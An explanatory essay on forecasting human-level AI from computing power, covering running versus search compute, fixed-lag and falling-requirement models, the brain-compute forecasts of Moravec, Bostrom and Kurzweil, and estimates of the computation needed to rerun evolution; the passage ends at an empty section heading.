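# Forecasting when AI will be built if the hardware arrives before the search that finds it

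## What separates enough computing power from a working AI?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means a system that matches or exceeds people in virtually all cognitive tasks. People have tried to forecast its arrival for decades, and many have started from computing power, which is easy to measure and has grown at a fairly steady rate. These forecasters usually estimate how much computation a human brain performs, extend the trend in computer prices to find when a machine of that power will be cheap, and predict human-level AI for about that time.

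The last step in the forecast, from enough hardware to a working AI, is the doubtful one. A machine fast enough to run a program is of little use without the program, and finding the program may take vastly more computation than running it, or ideas that computation alone does not supply. The date when enough hardware exists is therefore separate from the date when someone builds a working system, and a forecast has to justify its estimate of the gap separately.

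### Running compute and search compute

Computer scientists count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications of the kind a pocket calculator does. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to one well-known forecast, keeps FLOP, the total number of operations, apart from FLOP/s, the number that a machine performs each second. The difference is that between the distance on a car's odometer and the speed on its dial. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s gets through almost 10^20 FLOP in a day. (Older papers write FLOPS for the speed.)

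Running compute is the processing speed, in FLOP/s, that a finished system needs to operate. Search compute is the total number of FLOP used to find or train the system. For most current AI, the search is called training. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training process repeatedly tries the network on examples, measures the error and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a blog post for lay readers, describes this as "a massive amount of trial-and-error".

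Finding an AI can take far more computing power than running it. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated both amounts for "transformative AI", which she defines as AI with an impact on the world as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Her central guess for running compute was 10^16 FLOP/s at human speed. For search compute, her medians ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP if developers train a large neural network with the methods of 2020. At the low end of that range, a single machine that could run the finished system at the pace of a human worker would need about 30 million years to find it.

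The computing power needed to run an AI also varies with how good the program is. AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015) gives the example of the game of Go, in which a weak algorithm can compete with a strong one if it has much more hardware. Human-level AI might likewise need far less computing power than a brain, or far more.

### How an evolutionary search works

Evolutionary search is the most straightforward way to get a program that nobody knows how to write. Suppose the goal is a program that plays draughts well. Each candidate evaluates a board position by combining 10,000 numerical weights, and before every move it evaluates 50 positions that could follow. The search starts with a population of 1,000 programs with random weights, so nearly all of them play terribly. Each program plays 200 games against a fixed opponent, and its score is the share it wins. This kind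 of test is called the fitness function. The computer keeps the 100 programs with the highest scores, which is called selection. It then copies each one ten times and makes small random changes to the weights of every copy, which is called mutation. The cycle repeats with these 1,000 new programs.

Most mutations are harmful or have no effect. A few help, and the programs that carry them win more games and leave more copies in the next generation. After 10,000 generations the population may play well, although nobody specified what a good position looks like.

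Judging a position takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 20,000 FLOP, so a move takes 10^6 FLOP, and a program that makes one move a second has a running compute of 10^6 FLOP/s. Scoring a program takes 200 games. If the program makes 50 moves in each game, that comes to 10,000 moves and 10^10 FLOP. Making a mutated copy takes perhaps ten operations per weight, or 10^5 FLOP, so scoring a program takes about 100,000 times as much compute as producing it. One generation takes 10^13 FLOP, and the whole search takes 10^17. A machine just fast enough to run the winning program at one move a second would need some 3,000 years to complete that search.

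Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, call the fitness function "typically the most computationally expensive component" of an evolutionary algorithm. Generating a random mutation takes little computation, but learning whether it helped requires running the variant for long enough to show its quality, and often many times, because luck can decide a single game. Testing for general intelligence could take very long runs, since Shulman and Bostrom think the test would plausibly have to simulate brain development, learning and thought. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that a brain performs something like 10^15 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^24 FLOP over 30 years of growing up. If every candidate had to live that long before it could be scored, each score would require that much computation. By comparison, Cotra's estimate for all the nervous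 systems in evolutionary history is about 10^41 FLOP.

Modern training wastes much less than blind mutation, because the computer calculates which way to nudge each parameter. The length of the test still governs the bill. Cotra's formula is

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

Here F is the FLOP the system performs per second of experience. H, the "effective horizon length", is the number of seconds of experience that pass before the system gets a usable signal of success or failure. KP^α is the number of such signals it needs, which grows with the number of parameters P at a rate set by the constants K and α. A language model can get a signal from each word it predicts. A program that plays the video game StarCraft may get one only when the game ends, after ten minutes, and in natural selection an animal's lifetime yields one signal, whether it reproduced. Increasing H from one second to three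 years multiplies the training FLOP by about 10^8.

Engineers can sometimes shorten H by rewarding intermediate steps. In Cotra's example, the trainers of a coffee-making system can reward it for reaching the kitchen and for putting on the pot, before it finishes a cup. It is an open question whether general intelligence has intermediate steps that work as well. Shulman and Bostrom find it plausible that a well-designed artificial test would take far fewer operations than a simulated lifetime, though they grant that a sceptic could insist on an environment close to the one our ancestors evolved in.

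### Three dates

The running-hardware date is when a machine could run a human-level program, if someone had one. The search-hardware date is when a project could pay for a search that would find such a program using already known methods. The arrival date is when somebody builds a human-level AI system.

Decades can pass between the running-hardware date and the search-hardware date. In the draughts example, a project needs about 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s to finish its search within a year, some 3,000 times the speed that play requires. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2012 that commodity computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, a 3,000-fold increase takes 23 years. A richer project could buy 3,000 machines instead of waiting, so the gap depends on money as well as hardware. But with Cotra's figures, avoiding the wait would take about 30 million machines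 running for a year at the low end of her range, and some 300 trillion at the high end.

The system may still arrive before the search-hardware date if people find a shortcut. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, wrote the general form of its evaluation function themselves instead of using an evolutionary search to find it. They used the computer to set the weights (how much a safe king matters against space in the centre, for instance) from thousands of master games. Epoch AI similarly argues, about Cotra's forecast, that the date when someone could train one giant model is a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI arrives, because such training is an unusually brute-force way to build it.

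The bound is soft because AI can also arrive later than the hardware it needs. A project might be able to pay for the computation but lack the data or training environments, as Cotra acknowledged to Filan. The training run also takes time. Cotra expects that developers can split most large runs among many machines working at once, but she is less sure they can do this for searches on the scale of evolution. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* allows up to four years for engineering, training and economic effect, though this figure is its author's guess.

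Those delays are modest, but the delay could be much longer if AI still requires new ideas. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) describes AI research as subject to serial bottlenecks, because progress needs rare inventions and researchers cannot plan the next experiment until they have the result of the last. He suggests that ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot beat a thousand people working for ten.

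### A fixed lag or a falling requirement

The simplest way to model the gap is to add some years to the date when hardware can run the AI. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, describe a version they find in several earlier writers. In this version, the software will probably follow within two decades of processing power beyond the brain's becoming inexpensive, which puts human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg's summary of their talk allows 30 years, counted from cheap hardware in 2040. He notes that critics usually attack this premise by arguing that good hardware does not show anyone how to write good software. It is also unclear why the allowance should be 20 or 30 years rather than 100.

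Issawiki's *Hardware argument for AI timelines* proposes measuring the lag by comparing when computers reached the power of some animal's brain with when programs reached that animal's intelligence. If the delay averages 40 years, the forecaster adds 40 years to the date of cheap human-level hardware. If the delay has been shrinking, the forecaster extrapolates that trend. But it is hard to decide when a program has matched an animal, and estimates can differ by as much as the lag itself. Issawiki quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who points out that Bostrom placed insect-level AI in the 1970s, while decades later people were still describing new systems as roughly insect-level.

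The other approach does without a lag. Let C(t) be the FLOP that the best-funded project can spend on one search in year t, and let R(t) be the FLOP that the search requires with the methods known in that year. C(t) rises as hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow. R(t) falls as researchers learn to do the same thing with less computation, which forecasters call algorithmic progress. The system arrives in the first year when C(t) is at least as large as R(t). Cotra's forecast has this structure, and *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* builds on it, with the change that spending on research determines how fast hardware and algorithms improve. If both curves are steady exponentials, the waiting time is

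years to arrival = G / (c + r)

where G is the initial gap in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), c is the number of orders of magnitude that C(t) gains each year, and r is the number that R(t) loses.

In an imaginary world, an affordable machine runs at 10^14 FLOP/s in year 0, and the largest project can run about 300 of them for a year, for a total of 10^24 FLOP. A human-level program would need 10^16 FLOP/s to run, and finding it with year-0 methods would take 10^36 FLOP. Machines become ten times as fast for the same price every five years, budgets stay flat, and algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for the search tenfold every ten years.

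An affordable machine reaches 10^16 FLOP/s in year 10, so a forecaster who believes in a lag of 30 years predicts arrival in year 40. In the falling-requirement model the gap is 12 orders of magnitude. Hardware closes 0.2 of an order a year and knowledge another 0.1, so the curves meet after 12 / 0.3 = 40 years, at 10^32 FLOP. Without any algorithmic progress the search would have stayed out of reach until year 60. The two models agree on year 40 only because a lag of 30 years happens to suit these numbers. When the assumptions change, they come apart:

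| Change to the imaginary world | Arrival with a fixed 30-year lag | Arrival with a falling requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 40 | Year 40 |
| Hardware improves twice as fast | Year 35 | Year 24 |
| Hardware stops improving in year 10 | Year 40 | Year 100 |
| A discovery in year 20 cuts the requirement a thousandfold | Year 40 | Year 30 |

The halt in hardware progress does not change the date the fixed-lag model predicts, because hardware cheap enough to run the AI already exists by year 10. The date stays the same even though the halt removes most of the growth that would have made the search affordable. A forecaster could revise the lag after such news, but the model provides no way to work out by how much.

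For that reason it is better to reason from a falling requirement, though the forecast is only as reliable as the starting figure. Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative model spans about 22 orders of magnitude. In the imaginary world, each order of magnitude in R(t) moves the arrival date by a little over three years, so that uncertainty would span more than 70 years. The smooth decline of R(t) is also an assumption. If Sandberg is right about serial bottlenecks, the requirement might hardly move for decades and then drop all at once, so steady growth in C(t) would be little help in predicting the date.

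### Hardware overhang

If the software comes late, the result may be a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. In the opposite case, the software is ready before the hardware to run it is cheap, and the first systems are expensive and rare. Writers also use "overhang" more loosely. *Computing Overhang*, for instance, applies the term to any situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than before.

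According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish, running on a 1994 personal computer, plays at the level that Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach in 1997. Personal computers could therefore have run a champion-level program years before anyone had written one efficient enough to play that well on them. The comparison covers only the computing power needed to run the programs, not the human work and computation that went into finding the better one.

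An overhang can also arise when computing power was the obstacle all along, provided that the obstacle was search compute. In the table's imaginary world, an affordable machine in year 40 runs at 10^22 FLOP/s and the program needs 10^16. One machine could therefore run a million copies, and the 300 machines that carried out the search could run 300 million. The suddenness of the effects depends partly on the number of copies. These figures are upper limits, however, because a program needs more than FLOP/s. *Measuring hardware overhang* points out that some algorithms may be impossible to run without chips that have large amounts of memory. If human-level AI is one of them, much of the older hardware would not count towards the overhang.

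## What did forecasts based on the brain's computing power predict?

In the 1970s John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and lacked only the right programs. His student Hans Moravec disagreed because of his work on making a robot see. The laboratory's computer needed hours to match two views of one scene, and human vision does far more in a tenth of a second. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec argued that computers had about a millionth of the power needed, and that a crash programme could close the gap in ten years by wiring together millions of the new microprocessors.

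Nobody paid for the programme, so Moravec began to forecast when ordinary progress would deliver the same computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made similar forecasts. The three differed over how much time to allow for the software.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec first estimated the brain's computing power in 1974, when he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he looked for a part of the nervous system whose job a computer could already do and chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

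Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the calculation. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals edges or movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten such images a second. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a computer doing the retina's job needs

10^6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

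The human brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain computes as much per cubic centimetre, the whole of it is worth about 10^14 instructions per second. (Moravec writes this as 100 million MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. For estimates this rough, an instruction is close enough to a FLOP.)

The 1988 book had scaled up by the number of neurons instead, which gave 10^13. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He argued that one large neuron uses about as many resources as two half its size, so he expected evolution to maximize the computation in each unit of volume.

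The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected to this step in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He wrote that volume is a poor guide when the tissues have such different structures, and that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure was too small, although his own ratio implies that it was too large. Sandberg also made an estimate that does not use the retina. He treated the cortex as 10^8 columns of neurons with 10^14 links between them, each carrying about 100 signals a second, and arrived at 10^16 operations per second. Moravec granted that the retina is not typical, and said that he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. He could not say whether using the retina made his estimate too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, so it may have evolved to be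 unusually well packed, or it may have been unable to evolve the best designs.

Moravec also checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's specialised chips did the work of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were closely matched and so support the estimate. But nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

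The estimate also assumes very good software. Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 per second, which Moravec says is probably too few to simulate one. His figure assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. He did not know how to write those programs, so AI could run on this little compute only if somebody found them.

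### Why Moravec waited for cheap machines

In 1988 Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a personal computer to do so by about 2030. He based his date for human-level AI on the personal computer. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalls predicting in *Mind Children* that personal computers would achieve humanlike performance in forty years, or about 2028.

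His reason was partly economic. He argued that nobody would use a rare supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less money. A machine with human abilities would make sense only when its "brain" cost about $1,000. He also believed that AI advances at the rate that ordinary researchers' computers improve. From 1960 to 1990, by his account, general computer power grew 100,000-fold, but the typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers' budgets shrank and they bought smaller and smaller machines. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years, programs began to read printed text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country.

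The economist Robin Hanson doubted that this record showed what Moravec thought it did. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they saw that computing power was the limit there. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and progress on such problems need not follow the hardware. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computers, but maintained that computing power determined the pace of progress under existing conditions. Later experience has favoured Moravec. Language was a standard example of a problem limited by knowledge, and language models have since acquired much of that knowledge through training on large computers.

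By 1998 Moravec had raised his brain estimate tenfold, but the price of computing had fallen faster than he had assumed, so his date for the hardware hardly changed. He now expected home computers to reach 10^14 instructions per second before 2030. For the arrival of AI itself, he described four generations of robots, a decade each, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. The first would appear by about 2010, which puts humanlike reasoning around 2040. He was not consistent about this date. He told one commentator on his paper that he was working "patiently towards AI around 2020", and in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

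### Bostrom and Kurzweil

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10^14 as a lower bound on running compute and estimated the upper bound by counting synapses. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, of perhaps 5 bits each. The product is 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^17. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get such machines.

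He estimated separately when the software would be ready. He proposed to copy the brain's learning rules and the structure of a newborn's cortex, and then let the machine learn from experience as a child does. He thought the amount to copy might be small because the cortex is so adaptable. In one experiment he cites, researchers rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, and that region became sensitive to visual features. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough to do this in about fifteen years, or by 2012.

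Bostrom noticed that the lower bound depends on efficient substitutes for whole groups of neurons, which researchers may be unable to design until they have a complete working brain model to study. In that case, the first human-level system would have to use a less efficient brain model, so the later hardware date is the one that matters.

Bostrom's paper argues that superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, will arrive within the first third of the 21st century. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had meant to present the case for that date, and that all things considered he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

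In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used several comparisons between brain regions and programs, including Moravec's for the retina, to reach a cautious estimate of the brain's computing power: 10^16 calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. He expected scientists to scan the brain and work out how its regions function by the mid-2020s, and a computer to pass as human in conversation by 2029.

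| Forecast | Running compute of a brain, and method | Hardware date | Arrival date | Reason for the years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13, from the retina by neuron count | Supercomputer before 2010; personal computer about 2030 | About 2028 | Researchers have to wait for cheap machines |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14, from the retina by volume | Supercomputer by about 2008; $1,000 machine in the 2020s | About 2040, though he also gave 2020 and 2050 | Robots pass through animal stages first |
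| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17, from the retina and from synapses | Supercomputer 2004–2008 or 2015–2024 | A case for superintelligence by 2033 | Labs need access to the machines, and neuroscientists need until about 2012 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16, from several brain regions | Supercomputer about 2010; personal computer about 2020 | 2029 | Scientists have to reverse-engineer the brain |

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, reached a similar date by considering what it takes to train a system, whereas the other three had considered what it takes to run one. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. He later told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he had expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially, so that by the 2020s developers would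 be able to train a system on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime.

### How much the brain estimate matters

In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence on the brain for the research funder Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Some of the methods he compared count the signals that pass through synapses. Others scale up from a region that computers can imitate, as Moravec did, or use physics to estimate the most the brain could compute with the energy it consumes. Many of the estimates fall between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and he put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%.

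How many years this adds to a hardware date depends on how fast computers improve. If they double in speed every year, as Moravec observed in the late 1990s, going from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second takes 13 years. If they need 6.7 years for each factor of ten, as Shulman and Bostrom reported in 2012, it takes 27. The fastest supercomputers took about 18 years. IBM built one that could do 10^13 operations per second for the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in 2000, and its Summit supercomputer passed 10^17 in 2018.

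An error of two decades is serious, but too small to explain most disagreements about human-level AI. Cotra's estimate of search compute spans 22 orders of magnitude, a much wider range than the one for running compute, so even perfect knowledge of the brain's FLOP/s would leave most of the uncertainty.

### What happened to the predictions

The supercomputer that Moravec predicted in 1988 arrived about six years early and cost less than he expected. In 2004, engineers at Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. A year later, IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14, which Bostrom noted in a postscript was already above Moravec's revised estimate. Bostrom also wrote there that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred, and he said much the same in 2008. Human-level AI had still not arrived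 by 2010.

Commentators disagree about whether this counts as a failed prediction by Moravec. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critique of forecasts based on biology, opens with an imaginary conversation in which Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. In the comments, Yudkowsky added that Moravec might have changed his argument by 1998, after the first version had come to look less likely over the previous decade. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that this was uncharitable and probably rested on a misreading. He quoted a sentence in which Moravec gave 2010 for a $10 million supercomputer and 2030 for a personal computer, and he took the forecast to be somewhere between those years, with a wide margin of error. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes AI forecasts, skimmed *Mind Children* and found a prediction of human-equivalent computing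 power on a personal computer in 40 years, and a suggestion that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50.

The evidence favours Christiano. Kokotajlo found the forty-year date in the 1988 book itself, so Moravec did not make it up afterwards to rescue a failed forecast. Moravec gave 2010 as the date for hardware that he thought nobody would devote to AI. The cruder forecast that human-level AI would arrive as soon as some computer matched a brain did fail. The dates of 2028, 2029 and 2033 have not passed yet.

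### The missing search

The usual explanation for why human-level AI did not appear in the years after 2004 is that a brain's FLOP/s indicates only how much compute it takes to run a human-level program. By Moravec's 1988 figure, the Virginia Tech machine was fast enough to run one at human speed. But nobody had such a program, and the machine was too slow to do much of the search for one. Suppose that researchers in 2004 had a design that might learn as a child does, and that they needed to give it 30 years of experience to judge it. They would have had their first result in 2034. To test 1,000 designs within a year, they would have needed 30,000 of these machines.

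Moravec also left trial and error out of a small model that he sent to Hanson in 1998. In the model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS and doubles in power every year at the same price, and human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS. With 1,000 researchers, the AI arrives in year 20, when the workstation is fast enough to run it. If the funders dismiss all but ten researchers and give each one a $10 million supercomputer, it arrives in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time, but in his model the AI arrives as soon as the researchers' computers are fast enough to run it.

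Hanson replied that the model needed the number of trials, the cost of each trial, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. He said the model as it stood implied that, if extra researchers did not get in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap. That plan is absurd because it ignores what researchers learn before then, some of which they can learn only by trying things on the computers they have.

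Bostrom's plan avoids a blind search because neuroscientists would copy a design that evolution had already found. The gap in his forecast therefore depends on what neuroscientists know, and faster computers shorten it only by helping them learn more. No trend comparable to the one for hardware supported his fifteen-year estimate. By 2012, neuroscientists still did not know the brain's learning rules well enough to build a human-level system from them.

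### The defence of Moravec

Carl Shulman defended Moravec in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He conceded that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts, and that both Moravec and Kurzweil had been surprised when the price of computing began to fall more slowly. But he thought Moravec's methods looked good given how hard the problem was, because an AI boom that used enormous computing power had come in about the region Moravec named. He added that Moravec had expected the work to take far more computation than one human lifetime's worth.

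Moravec knew that training a robot would take more computation than running it. In his paper, he expected manufacturers to train robots on large computers, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the one inside each robot, and then copy the results into every machine they sold. A computer with 1,000 times the power of a brain does 1,000 years of a brain's computation in one year, or about 33 childhoods of 30 years each.

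The timing of the boom fits as well. At Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second, the brain performs about 10^23 operations in 30 years. Cotra's figure for the brain is ten times higher, which gives 10^24. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, understood 10^24 to be about ten times what developers were using for the largest models of 2021. By Moravec's estimate, then, developers had just reached one lifetime's computation when AI was beginning to attract very large investments.

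Moravec's choice of a cheap machine also helps his forecast more than he seems to have intended. When $1,000 buys the power of one brain, $10 million buys the power of 10,000, enough to run more than 300 childhoods a year. A forecast that waits for cheap running compute therefore allows for a good deal of search compute too, while one that stops at the first adequate supercomputer allows for almost none. But Moravec chose $1,000 because a robot's brain has to cost less than a worker, so the price could easily allow too little for the search. At that price, even $10 billion would buy only about 3 × 10^28 operations in a year, about 1/300 of the lowest of Cotra's medians for training.

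Another commenter, the writer Gwern Branwen, read Moravec as making a weaker claim, that serious research can begin only once cheap hardware exists, with no commitment to how long the research would then take. This reading answers the charge that Moravec ignored software, but it means he did not forecast an arrival date, and it conflicts with the model he sent to Hanson. Kosoy raised a difficulty for those of Moravec's defenders who hold that researchers find good algorithms soon after the hardware for them appears. If that is so, and supercomputers passed his threshold years ago, human-level AI should have followed quickly. The defenders can answer that the relevant threshold is the one for ordinary researchers' machines, or the one for training, and that both came later.

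Moravec's forecast has held up better than its critics acknowledge, but he never estimated the size of the search. When Hanson pressed him, he said that engineers could manage the search because evolution had produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments", including failures, and because engineers had already repeated much of that work. He did not say how much computation each experiment would take.

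## How much computation would it take to repeat evolution?

Moravec's figure of 10^18 survival experiments may be far too low. Shulman and Bostrom mention a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. A count of creatures is also a poor guide to computation, because it treats a bacterium's life and an elephant's life as requiring the same amount.

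Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons, since a computer that tests artificial animals would plausibly have to simulate their brains. Cotra later counted the operations that nervous systems perform. Both estimated the compute needed to rerun evolution literally, simulating every brain that natural selection had to work with. Nobody proposes to do this, but the estimate is useful as an upper bound, because a project with enough compute for a rerun could search for human-level AI using the process that produced human intelligence.

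### Counting neurons

Before brains could evolve, cells had to evolve the chemistry that supplies them with energy, and this may have taken up a large part of evolution's search. Engineers can skip that part because computers run on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom therefore start with the first nervous systems, which evolved less than a billion years ago. This makes the job far smaller, since about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single cells are alive today but only about 10^19 insects. Baum disagrees with this starting point because, he argues, the way genomes are organised is older than any brain and had already made evolution's search more efficient. If he is right, engineers would have to find an equally good way to encode their candidates, and the estimate leaves out the computation needed to find it.

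Most neurons are in insects. A honeybee has just under a million neurons and a fruit fly has 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom estimate on the high side by giving every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. They multiply this by ten to cover small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which brings the total to 10^25 neurons. Humans made up less than a ten-millionth of that, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each.

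A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the computer has to simulate

10^25 neurons × 3 × 10^16 seconds = 3 × 10^41 neuron-seconds

The total FLOP is this number of neuron-seconds multiplied by c, the FLOP needed to simulate one neuron for one second. Shulman and Bostrom instead give the speed of a machine that would finish the whole simulation in a year. It would have to simulate 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than real time, so its speed would be 10^25 × 10^9 × c, or 10^34 × c FLOP/s.

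The value of c depends on how much detail the simulation needs. The simplest models of a single neuron take about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of a real neuron, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as Hodgkin–Huxley. A program that imitates whole groups of neurons might need only a hundredth or a thousandth as much as the simplest models.

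| Model | FLOP/s per neuron (c) | Speed needed to finish in a year, FLOP/s | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simplest single neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches the table, but their own inputs give a lower end of 10^34, a thousand times higher than the one they report. To get 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to take only a thousandth of a FLOP per second, or one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps they subtracted the three orders of magnitude for the least demanding neuron models twice, though the paper does not show the intermediate steps. The correction strengthens their conclusion that even a century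 of continued hardware progress would not be enough. At the rate they quote, a century adds 15 orders of magnitude to the 10^16 FLOP/s of the fastest supercomputer of the time, which would just about reach 10^31 but fall well short of 10^34.

### Counting worms

Cotra's calculation has three factors:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The animals are nematodes, a phylum of small worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any moment. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses. At roughly one FLOP per synapse per second, a worm performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. Cotra counts time from when animals split off from other complex life, about 600 million years ago, and rounds it to 10^16 seconds.

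Cotra leaves out animals with larger brains because they are rare enough that their total computation is about the same as the worms'. Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s in total, and the worms perform 10^25. For nearly all of evolutionary history there were far fewer people or none, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed much the same. She therefore treats the average ancestor as a worm. She calls the resulting 10^41 FLOP the evolution anchor because it ties a guess about AI to a quantity from biology.

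In total FLOP, the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range is 3 × 10^41, very close to Cotra's figure. The agreement is partly luck, because two differences cancel. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, a thirtieth of the earlier count. But she assumes about 30 FLOP/s per neuron, compared with 1 FLOP/s in the least computationally demanding neuron models.

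The estimate for evolution also depends on how much computation an insect neuron performs. If 10^19 insects have fruit-fly brains and their neurons work at the same rate as the worms', they add 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s, three times the worms' contribution. Cotra's figure for the human brain implies about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, the insects would add 10^28 FLOP/s, and the total for evolution would rise to about 10^44 FLOP. The insect count is deliberately generous, so this total is probably too high, but the evolution anchor could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred even if we accept the method.

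Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on her evolution hypothesis than on any of her others, and she gave it a spread of about five orders of magnitude. She thought engineers could improve on evolution in fairly obvious ways, which was a reason to centre the estimate below 10^41. She kept it at 10^41 to make up for computation she had not counted. For example, properly simulating the DNA of the smallest ancestors might take more computation than simulating their few neurons.

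In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review of the disputes about Cotra's figure, Ahuja and Schmidt find numbers of this size hard to take seriously. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. Cotra's estimate implies that the world's worms perform that much computation every two seconds. But nearly all of the worms' computation went into crawling and feeding rather than finding better brains. The comparison therefore suggests that evolution was a very inefficient search, and it gives little reason to think that Cotra miscounted.

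### Does the world need simulating too?

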